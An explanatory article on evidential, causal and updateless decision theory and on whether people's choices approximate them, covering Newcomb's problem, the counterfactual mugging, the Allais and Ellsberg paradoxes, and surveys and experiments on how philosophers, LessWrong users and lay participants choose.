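# Do people approximate evidential or updateless decision theory?

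## What do evidential, causal and updateless decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or should choose, when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that an agent should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to consider only what each act would cause. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of posts on the internet forum LessWrong in 2009, tells an agent to follow the plan that looked best before it learned what situation it was in.

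All three are proposals about how to choose rationally. Whether people follow any of them, even roughly, is a separate question. Answering it requires knowing when the theories prescribe different choices, which happens only in rather odd situations.

### The evidential and causal rules

A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and a probability here is the agent's own degree of confidence. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead; failing is worth −8 after study and −2 after fun. She concludes that she should not study, because she would prefer to have had fun whether she passes or fails. Her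 mistake is to ignore that studying raises her chance of passing. If she is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without it, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

So the probabilities have to vary with the act. EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities. For an act a and its possible outcomes o, an agent following EDT maximises

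EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where P(o | a) is how confident the agent would be of o on learning that it had done a. An agent following CDT maximises

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o).

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention: one imagines setting the act from outside, so that it no longer tells us anything about its usual causes. (CDT has other formulations, which agree with this one in the cases below.)

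Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, locate the exact point at which the two formulas diverge. Let s be some hidden state of the world that the act cannot affect, though s may influence both the act and the outcome. Then

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) · P(s).

EDT and CDT differ only in the last factor, which is P(s | a) in EDT and P(s) in CDT. The agent's confidence about s can therefore depend on the act under EDT but not under CDT. The rules can disagree only when the act has diagnostic value, meaning that it is evidence about facts it does not cause. Otherwise, P(s | a) equals P(s) and the rules agree.

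### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), she has been right 99% of the time.

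Let utility equal dollars. For an agent following EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT therefore favours taking one box by a wide margin. An agent following CDT reasons that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change the contents of the boxes. If p is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

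The predictor does not need to be anywhere near 99% accurate. If she is right with probability q about either kind of chooser, EDT favours one box whenever

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000,

which works out to q > 0.5005. Anything above 50.05% will do, because the million is so large beside the thousand. On this ground Everitt and colleagues argue that problems of this shape are fairly common in ordinary life. Spouses predict whether their partners will be faithful and employers predict whether their employees are trustworthy, and although such predictions are seldom very good, they are often better than chance.

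Philosophers still disagree about the right answer. Defenders of one-boxing argue that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave rich. Others argue that a friend who could see inside that box would advise taking both, whether it was full or empty. For describing how people choose, the important points are that each argument corresponds to a definite calculation and that either might persuade somebody.

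EDT and CDT can also disagree when there is no predictor. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker who falsely believes that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose smoking adds 1 to her utility and cancer takes away 10, and she thinks cancer is 80% likely if she smokes and 20% likely if she does not. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so she should abstain. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1, since it cannot give her the gene. Defenders of EDT reply that if the gene works through a desire to smoke, she can already feel that desire, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene. On this reading, EDT lets her smoke. The reply depends on how well an agent knows its own motives, because P(o | a) is a probability given the act and everything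 else the agent knows.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy

Two players in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect without communicating. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

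If the other player is an exact copy who is bound to choose the same way, an EDT agent compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. A CDT agent assumes its choice doesn't affect the probability p that the copy cooperates. It therefore expects 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects.

For people, the interesting case is another player who is merely similar. If the other player matches one's choice 90% of the time, then under EDT cooperation has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 and defection 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A player who follows EDT may thus cooperate purely out of self-interest. Cooperation stops being the better choice when the chance of a match falls to 75%, but this threshold depends on the payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares set the dilemma in dollars, with $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection, $1,001,000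 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator. These are the four payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction, so the threshold is again 50.05%. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

### Choosing a plan before the facts are in

In all these cases the agent chooses without having learned the hidden fact. UDT differs from EDT when the agent has learned something first.

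The probabilities an agent holds before an observation are its prior. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. Agents following EDT or CDT update, and then look for the best act. An agent following UDT compares whole policies instead. A policy is a function that assigns an act to every situation the agent might observe, and the value of a policy π is

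EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o),

where P is the prior. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the procedure out in two steps: find the mapping from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility, a calculation that uses no input at all, and then, on receiving an input, return whatever that mapping assigns to it.

The counterfactual mugging, from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), shows the effect best. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. (This is the version in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced what later became UDT. Nesov's original swaps heads and tails.) The coin has come up heads, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money. The game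 will never be repeated.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After heads, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. An agent following UDT pays because it compares the policies only by their value before the toss. An agent following EDT refuses because it has updated on heads. The $10,000 now has probability zero whatever the agent does, so paying is not evidence of any gain. An agent following CDT also refuses. The EDT and CDT agents are asked only after the coin lands heads, but both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss, as the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes.

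Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at telling who will pay offers a lift to town in return for payment on arrival, which she cannot enforce. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) puts the loss from being left behind at $1,000,000. Suppose the fare is $1,000 and the driver judges correctly 99% of the time. A policy of paying then costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and a policy of not paying costs 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. But once the agent is in town, it knows it has been rescued, so both EDT and CDT treat paying as a loss of $1,000. EDT and CDT agents therefore don't pay, and the driver, foreseeing this, nearly always leaves them in the desert. A UDT agent follows the policy of paying, so it nearly always gets the lift.

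*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game in which updateless reasoning matters without a magical predictor or a promise. The game only requires one player, Bob, to reason well about what sort of player Alice is. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards an honest estimate. When Alice holds a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing costs 25 cents. An updateless Alice hides her low card because that policy has the lower average cost.

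An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, since its policy may prescribe different acts for different observations. In one of Dai's examples, the agent must predict each draw from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The best policy is to predict red with a probability equal to the share of red balls left, as an agent who updates would. Updating and planning ahead lead to different acts only when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another.

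What UDT recommends also depends heavily on the prior. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined an opposite of Omega who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the prior gives probability p to meeting this opposite and 1 − p to meeting Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Demski and Garrabrant wonder in passing whether people implicitly do something like UDT, but they also point out that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise. People cannot do this, which is one reason it is hard to say what a person's policy is.

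### Two separate differences, and several versions of UDT

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sort decision theories by two independent features: the kind of dependence an agent considers when it asks what would follow from its choice, and whether it evaluates acts after updating or policies before updating. An updateless theory can therefore be either evidential or causal, so "UDT" names a family of theories.

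Updateless theories differ in how they compute P(o | π), the probability of outcome o under policy π. An evidential version conditions on the policy, as EDT conditions on an act, while a causal version intervenes on it. The causal version one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor studied the agent's policy, which therefore helped cause her prediction. It does not cooperate with a copy of itself, because changing its own policy has no physical effect on the copy's. Dai's own proposal and Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory use a third kind of dependence, logical dependence. Two calculators give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. Similarly, an agent that decides what its decision procedure outputs also decides what every other instance of that procedure outputs, including the one in its copy. Such an agent cooperates with its copy but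 would also smoke in the gene example, because the gene is not an instance of its decision procedure.

Nobody has a satisfactory general account of logical dependence. Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts, one using graphs and the other using formal proofs, and find faults in both. This gap matters most for agents who are similar but not identical, as people always are. If another player reasons somewhat as I do, I can apply the evidential version by estimating how often our choices match. But to apply the logical version, I need to know how far the other player's reasoning counts as an instance of mine, and there is no agreed way to find that out.

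The table below gives MacDermott and colleagues' verdicts on Newcomb's problem and on the dilemma with an exact copy. The other two columns follow from the calculations above, assuming the predictor or driver responds to the agent's policy.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Counterfactual mugging | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | cooperate | refuse | do not pay |
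| CDT | two boxes | defect | refuse | do not pay |
| Updateless, evidential | one box | cooperate | pay | pay |
| Updateless, causal | one box | defect | pay | pay |
| Updateless, logical | one box | cooperate | pay | pay |

Taking one box therefore doesn't show whether someone is following EDT or one of the updateless theories. Telling them apart requires a case like the mugging or the hitchhiker, where the person already knows how things turned out and would only lose money by keeping to the plan.

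## What would it mean for a person to approximate one of these theories?

EDT, CDT and UDT are normative theories of how an agent ought to choose, while descriptive decision theory studies how people actually choose. A normative theory may also describe people, but nobody expects an exact match, so the serious claim is that people approximate one of the three. That could mean that a person's choices resemble those the theory prescribes, that the person's brain computes something like the theory's formula, or that experience moves the person towards the choices it prescribes. Each could be true while the others are false.

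### Choices, processes and convergence

The most modest claim is only about people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) presents the cautious reading of expected utility theory, on which one can describe people as if they attached utilities and probabilities to outcomes and ranked their acts accordingly. Such an as-if model doesn't describe what goes on in anyone's head.

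To support an as-if claim about EDT, an experimenter would need to show that choices respond to diagnostic value. In Newcomb's problem, people should become more willing to take one box as the predictor becomes more accurate, although accuracy makes no difference under CDT. Strictly, EDT implies a sudden switch at 50.05% accuracy, but people who apply it with errors, and err less often when the expected loss is larger, would shift gradually. UDT can be tested with the counterfactual mugging, where raising the prize for tails should make people more willing to pay after heads, even though they can no longer win it. If choices stayed the same under such changes, that would be evidence against the as-if claim.

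A bolder claim is that the brain actually estimates something like P(o | a), or compares policies using a prior. Choices that match the theory's cannot establish this, since someone might take one box because of a rule against being greedy. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, complain that even behavioural economists, who set out to be psychologically realistic, often add parameters to fit people's choices without explaining the process behind them. Better evidence would include what people look up before choosing, what they say while thinking aloud, and which mistakes they make under time pressure. A one-boxer who never asks how accurate the predictor is probably isn't calculating as EDT prescribes.

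The claim that people converge on a theory can be true even if they start far from it. Research on expected utility shows what evidence for convergence could look like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacCrimmon (1968) gave business executives arguments for and against principles that their choices had violated, and the executives corrected some of the violations but kept others. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) instead showed people the outcome of each choice they made, and one well-known kind of violation became significantly less common.

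Reflection and feedback could lead people toward different theories, though. Somebody who plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly will see one-boxers get rich, but an afternoon of thinking about the problem may lead someone to accept the argument for taking both boxes. Anyone who claims that people converge on a theory therefore has to say what sort of experience is supposed to cause the convergence.

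### Why everyday choices rarely help

Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, because the two theories give the same results in normal circumstances. If so, watching people make ordinary decisions would not show which of the two they approximate.

EDT, CDT and UDT all recommend the same choice to someone who has read the weather forecast and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. EDT and CDT agree because her decision gives her no further evidence about the rain. UDT agrees with them because what she does on days with a wet forecast doesn't affect how she fares on days with a dry one.

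Everitt and colleagues point out that spouses and employers make Newcomb-like predictions all the time, but these predictions usually come with ordinary causal reasons that favour the same act. An employee may lose her job if she steals and earn more trust next year if she doesn't, so CDT can recommend honesty on those grounds alone. The fact that most employees are honest is therefore little evidence about which theory they resemble. Researchers need cases, mostly artificial ones, in which the causal reasons are absent or favour the other act.

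### All three theories assume expected utility

There is a more basic obstacle. All three theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility, and people often do not.

The French economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953. It consists of two choices between lotteries:

| Choice | Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
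| First | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Second | D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, 17 of 29 participants did. Let the utility of nothing be 0. Preferring A to B then means that

u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m), or 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m).

Preferring D to C means that 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m), which is the opposite, so no utilities for the three prizes can produce both preferences.

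The violated axiom is independence, which requires that a person's ranking of two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing this with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

Choosing a lottery gives no evidence about how the draw will come out, and there is no earlier observation for a policy to respond to, so EDT, CDT and UDT all rule out the Allais preferences. A theorist can reconcile the theories with these preferences by saying that winning nothing feels worse to someone who has turned down a certain million, and is therefore a different outcome with lower utility. That may well be true of some people, but a theorist who is allowed to redescribe outcomes after seeing the choices can make the theories fit nearly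 any behavior.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example is a deeper challenge, because it questions whether people have probabilities at all. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, yet most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow counts equally towards both bets. Savage's sure-thing principle, another axiom of expected utility, requires people to ignore yellow for that reason.

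Violations of this kind matter most for UDT, which ranks policies by a single prior over everything the agent might observe. If people lack definite probabilities for the colour of a ball, they are unlikely to have them for all the situations they might face.

### Could one theory still be the nearest fit?

A theory can describe people incorrectly and still predict their choices fairly well. *Descriptive Decision Theory* treats expected utility as an inadequate description of how people choose, yet *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) reports that it predicts the values people assign to lotteries more accurately than the lotteries' average payoffs do. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people misweigh probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, predicts those values more accurately still.

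Whether a person's choices approximate a theory depends on how much error one allows. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) analysed three large online experiments with 3,724 participants. Each participant divided points between two accounts 25 times, at varying prices, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each had a 50% chance. Only five people chose exactly as a risk-averse maximiser of expected utility would. For everyone else, the researchers calculated how far one would have to distort the person's probabilities (or, equivalently, utilities or prices) to make the choices fit. In one of the two American samples, the median distortion amounts to treating a 50% chance as about 78% in at least one choice.

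But when Echenique and colleagues allowed for people misperceiving the prices, their test rejected expected utility for at most 30%, 11% and 21% of the participants in the three experiments. These percentages depended heavily on how much misperception they assumed, and assuming enough of it makes any set of choices fit expected utility. The claim that people approximate expected utility therefore means little unless we specify the size and kind of error.

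A theory can also fit well merely because it is flexible. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure this in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* A theory's completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that it achieves on real data. Its restrictiveness is how badly it fits randomly generated data, as an informative theory should. They found that a version of cumulative prospect theory with three adjustable parameters was nearly complete but not very restrictive, because it also fitted randomly generated valuations quite well.

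If an experimenter records only people's choices in Newcomb's problem, a theorist can make either EDT or CDT fit either choice by filling in the beliefs afterwards. Someone who takes both boxes may be following EDT while believing that the predictor is guessing, and someone who takes one box may be following CDT while believing that the choice affects the contents.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, suggests a stricter standard in which a theory is scored using parameter values that earlier research made plausible, not values fitted to the new data. On valuations of lotteries, expected utility kept 85% of the completeness it had when fitted, and prospect theory kept 66%. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of their expectations, kept only 3%. To test EDT comparably, researchers would have to measure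 beforehand how strongly people take an act as a sign of facts it does not cause.

If they do that, violations of expected utility need not spoil the comparison. Which probabilities a person uses is one question, and how the person combines them with utilities is another. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem treats a 1% chance as 10% and a 99% chance as 90%, a distortion large enough to produce Allais-like choices. With conditional probabilities, one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 to this player and two boxes are worth $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $101,000. With causal probabilities, two boxes still come out $1,000 ahead. The player violates all three theories as stated, but we could still ask whether the probabilities going into the choice are evidential or causal. (For UDT the separation is less clean, because people who violate independence may abandon a plan partway through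 for reasons of their own.)

### Limited time and limited minds

People might also fall short of these theories because the calculations are too hard. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, coined the term "bounded rationality" in 1957. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose behaviour suits the information and computing power people have.

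The same entry describes a difficulty raised by Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its standard forms. Suppose a person has to bet on some remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things she already accepts, so the theory requires her to know it, even if working it out would cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for that cost, but suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox.

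Current resource-rational models are built to do something close to this. They rank strategies for thinking by the quality of the resulting decisions minus a penalty for time and effort. Usually the modeller works out which strategy is best and assumes that learning or evolution led people to it, so the person does not have to work out how much to think.

On such a view, a person could approximate EDT because it takes little computation. Remembering what usually followed an act gives a rough estimate of P(o | a) without any account of causes. Horwich counts the causal theory's greater complexity against it, although his argument is about what is rational, not what brains can compute. UDT takes a great deal of computation. With two possible acts and 30 possible observations, there are already more than a billion policies to compare, so a person could only approximate it through shortcuts,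 such as a habit of keeping promises. A shortcut that works well in familiar situations may give no sensible answer in the strange ones where the theories recommend different acts.

### Does the brain have a built-in answer?

In a discussion on LessWrong, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, distinguished the brain's basic algorithm for learning and choosing from the models that a person learns by using it, which can include ideas about how to think. People are unsure what to do in Newcomb-like problems and disagree with one another. Byrnes inferred from this that the basic algorithm doesn't settle what to do in these problems, and that people's answers come from their learned models. He allowed that the algorithm and the models might also favor different choices.

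Another participant replied that people mostly agree on what the relevant arguments are, even when they disagree about which one wins. This suggests a shared algorithm that sometimes produces an uncertain result. But people may agree simply because most of those who discuss Newcomb's problem met it in a text that sets out both arguments. It would be stronger evidence of a shared algorithm if people who had never heard of the problem, in places with different intellectual traditions, came up with the same two arguments unprompted.

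If Byrnes is right, the process claim fails for the basic algorithm, and the as-if claim could hold for only some groups of people, depending on what they have learned. Surveys of philosophers would then be evidence only about philosophers. Byrnes thought that the basic algorithm loosely resembles a formal theory in which an agent learns to predict its own acts and their results. Another contributor to the discussion said that an agent following that theory refuses to pay in both the counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker. So even a fairly close resemblance to the theory would not make people updateless by nature.

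### Other explanations that a test must exclude

Even a well-chosen unusual case can mislead, because people may make the evidential or updateless choice for reasons that CDT accepts.

- They may believe in backward causation. A player who thinks that taking one box puts the million there is following CDT with an odd belief about causes. Experimenters have to ask about such beliefs separately.
- They may care about the other person. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, a player who values each unit of the other's payoff at more than half a unit of their own does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. CDT then recommends cooperation too.
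- They may be protecting their reputation. A rescued hitchhiker might pay because the driver will talk, or because they may need another lift someday. Anonymous, one-off choices reduce this motive, though habits formed in ordinary life may persist.
- They may misunderstand or disbelieve the instructions. This can distort results in either direction. A player who doubts that anyone could predict the choice may take both boxes even under EDT, and one who misses that the money is already in place may take one box under CDT.

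## What do people choose in Newcomb's problem?

In the earliest surveys and experiments, clear majorities of people outside philosophy took one box. More recent researchers have explained more carefully that the choice can't affect the prediction, and some have found majorities for two boxes. The split depends heavily on how experimenters present the problem, and many people who take one box may do so for reasons consistent with CDT.

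### The early results

Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American* in July 1973 and received so many letters that he asked Nozick to look through them. Nozick's reply makes up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The other 22 recommended cheating or said that the problem was impossible or contradictory. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) gives a larger count for the magazine's readers, in which 483 of 652 (74%) took one box. Both counts include only people who had read arguments for both sides and chose to write in.

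The letters are more useful as a record of people's reasons. Many one-boxers had calculated the expected value of each choice and said they would take one box if the predictor had at least a 0.5005 probability of being right. EDT gives the same threshold, so these readers were apparently using its formula, not just making the choice it recommends. Other readers said their choice would depend on when the predictor acted. If she acted after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that she would notice, and some hoped to switch to both at the last moment. If she had acted earlier, they would take both. This is causal reasoning, although it sometimes leads people to take one box. The novelist Isaac Asimov would have taken both boxes as a gesture in favour of free will, even though he expected to lose the million.

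MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled experiment in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. Greene and colleagues note that these participants may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction.

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tried to exclude that idea by using a computer program as the predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes the procedure in detail. Forty people first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. They then read that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their final choice. They could take an opaque box, which held either 250 points or nothing, or take the same box plus 20 points. They also read that, so far, 92% of people who took only the opaque box had found the points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. In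 the experiment, 65% of participants took only the opaque box.

With those figures, one box is worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points under EDT, and two boxes 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. The 35% who took both boxes gave up a large expected gain by EDT's standards, so even this result fits EDT only for a majority of participants.

Neal doubts that the experiment was a true Newcomb problem. The program did not exist, and participants probably spent little time deliberating. The stakes were about a dollar, so participants may have had aims other than money and may not have bothered to question the program's record. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has raised a different doubt. If participants thought the program had detected initial inclinations that they could already feel, EDT would also favour two boxes, for the same reason that it may let the smoker with the gene smoke. Neal accepts the reasoning but sees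 little sign that participants thought of the program that way.

### Philosophers and other people who know the arguments

Philosophers, by contrast, lean towards taking both boxes. In the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, about 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box, and 40% both. The rest were unsure, unfamiliar with the problem or held some other view. A LessWrong post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, compares groups from an earlier PhilPapers survey with LessWrong's own 2012 survey. The last column of the table below excludes people who did not pick a side.

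| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 217 | 18% | 16% | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty | 931 | 21% | 31% | 40% |
| Specialists in decision theory | 31 | 26% | 61% | 30% |
| LessWrong users | 1,183 | 61% | 7% | 90% |

Decision theorists and LessWrong users have both thought about the problem more than most people, yet they reach opposite conclusions, so reflection alone doesn't seem to lead people to a particular answer. The post suggests that LessWrong users nearly all agree because almost everything written about decision theory on the site had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Philosophical training might similarly persuade students to take both boxes, although students who already favour two-boxing may be more likely to become decision theorists. These figures fit Byrnes's view that people's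 answers come from ideas they have learned, not from anything built into the brain.

### Two experiments with opposite majorities

Greene and colleagues studied how people without this training choose, using a version of the problem adapted from the philosopher James Joyce. In it, the participant is on a game show, and the host offers them $1,000. Before the show, a machine predicted whether they would take it. If the machine predicted a refusal, the show paid $1 million into the participant's bank account. Otherwise, the show paid nothing. The machine has made two million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to taking one box.

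In experiment 1, 84 of 99 people (85%) one-boxed by refusing the money. In experiment 2, only 31 of 92 (34%) did, and the rest two-boxed.

The researchers had changed three things for experiment 2. They added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about contestants before they arrive and uses it to predict what they will do. They increased the number of questions checking that participants understood the payoffs from two to four. The original two were both about cases in which the machine predicts correctly, while the four were meant to cover every combination of choice and prediction. They also recruited participants from Prolific, a site for research volunteers, instead of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

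Greene and colleagues think the questions mattered most. Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their predictor worked, yet most of their participants took one box. Having to work out what happens when the machine is wrong may help people notice that their choice can't change whether the million is in the account. This is plausible, but the experiments made all three changes at once, so they can't show which was responsible.

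The exclusions make the comparison even harder. The researchers dropped 244 of 343 participants in experiment 1 and 228 of 320 in experiment 2, about 71% each time, for failing attention checks or comprehension questions. Those who remained in experiment 2 had passed a harder test on the payoffs than those in experiment 1. The extra questions may have changed people's minds, or they may have removed people who would have taken one box. To tell which happened, one would need to know how the excluded participants chose, or ask some people the extra questions only after they had chosen.

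These figures come from the archived manuscript, whose list of the four questions in experiment 2 repeats one question and omits the case in which the machine correctly predicts that the contestant will take the money. This is probably a misprint. If participants did see that list, they never had to work out that a contestant who takes the money after the machine predicts it ends up with only $1,000, and this could have made taking the money look better. The journal *Synthese* published the article in 2024, and a correction that March changed only one author's name and affiliation.

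### What two-boxers would rather learn

A person who takes both boxes may still hope to be the kind of person who takes one. Joyce distinguishes an act's "auspiciousness" (how good it would be to learn that one had done it) from its "efficacy" (how much good it would cause). On his account, causal decision theorists choose by efficacy alone, but they can agree that taking one box would be better news, since it is a sign of being rich. Joyce thinks this explains why people feel torn. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, saw no real difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, because the agent makes the news true by acting.

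Greene and colleagues tested whether ordinary two-boxers draw Joyce's distinction. After choosing, participants imagined waking up after a night out and briefly forgetting their choice, then said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Given the machine's record, learning that they had refused the $1,000 is worth about $1 million, and learning that they had taken it is worth about $1,000. A causal decision theorist who accepts Joyce's distinction should take the $1,000 and then hope to learn that they had refused it.

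In experiment 2, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the money. The other 5 answered as Joyce's theorist would, as did 6 of the 15 two-boxers in experiment 1. Preferences also matched choices for 76 of the 84 one-boxers in experiment 1 and 30 of the 31 in experiment 2.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that the two-boxers are causal decision theorists. If they had seen that taking the money was strong evidence of an empty account, but treated that evidence as irrelevant to the choice, they should have dreaded the news. Perhaps they didn't regard their choice as evidence at all. In that case EDT also recommends taking the extra $1,000, and we can't tell from their choice which theory they resemble.

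But the news question came right after the choice, so some people may have just stood by their answer, or thought they were being asked which decision they would be proud of. It would help to ask participants how likely they thought they were to get the million if they took the smaller sum, and how likely if they refused it.

Greene and colleagues also checked whether two-boxers care less about the past in general, since the usual argument for two boxes is that the past is fixed. They asked participants whether they would prefer a pill's pleasant or painful effects to be in the past or the future. People who prefer pleasures in the future and pains in the past are "future biased". In experiment 2, 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers were future biased, so future bias seems to have little to do with the choice.

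### Newcomb's problem for real money

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the largest recent experiments, with 1,305 participants in four studies, three of them played for real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The instructions stated that the contents could no longer change, but did not give the AI's accuracy. The AI did not actually make any predictions.

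The comparison group had the same payoffs, but a random device determined what went into Box B. Taking only Box B is then a mistake under both EDT and CDT, so this group shows how often people make that choice through confusion or for some unrelated reason.

In study 1, 41 of 100 people took one box with the AI predictor and 26 of 100 with a random wheel. In study 2, which had 601 participants, 45% took one box with the AI and 15% with a random generator. Some other participants first chatted with a bot that asked about their purchases, attitude to luck and regrets, then said it knew what they would do next. The chat made no significant difference, and 42% of this group took one box.

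CDT gives no reason to choose differently with the AI than with the random device, so the increase looks like a response to diagnostic value. But the participants' beliefs complicate this reading. With boxes worth $1 and $3, EDT favours taking one box only if the predictor's accuracy q satisfies 3q > 1 + 3(1 − q), or q > 2/3. In study 2, people thought on average that the AI would match their choice about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 in expectation and two boxes are worth $2.14, so anyone who held the average belief and followed EDT would have taken both.

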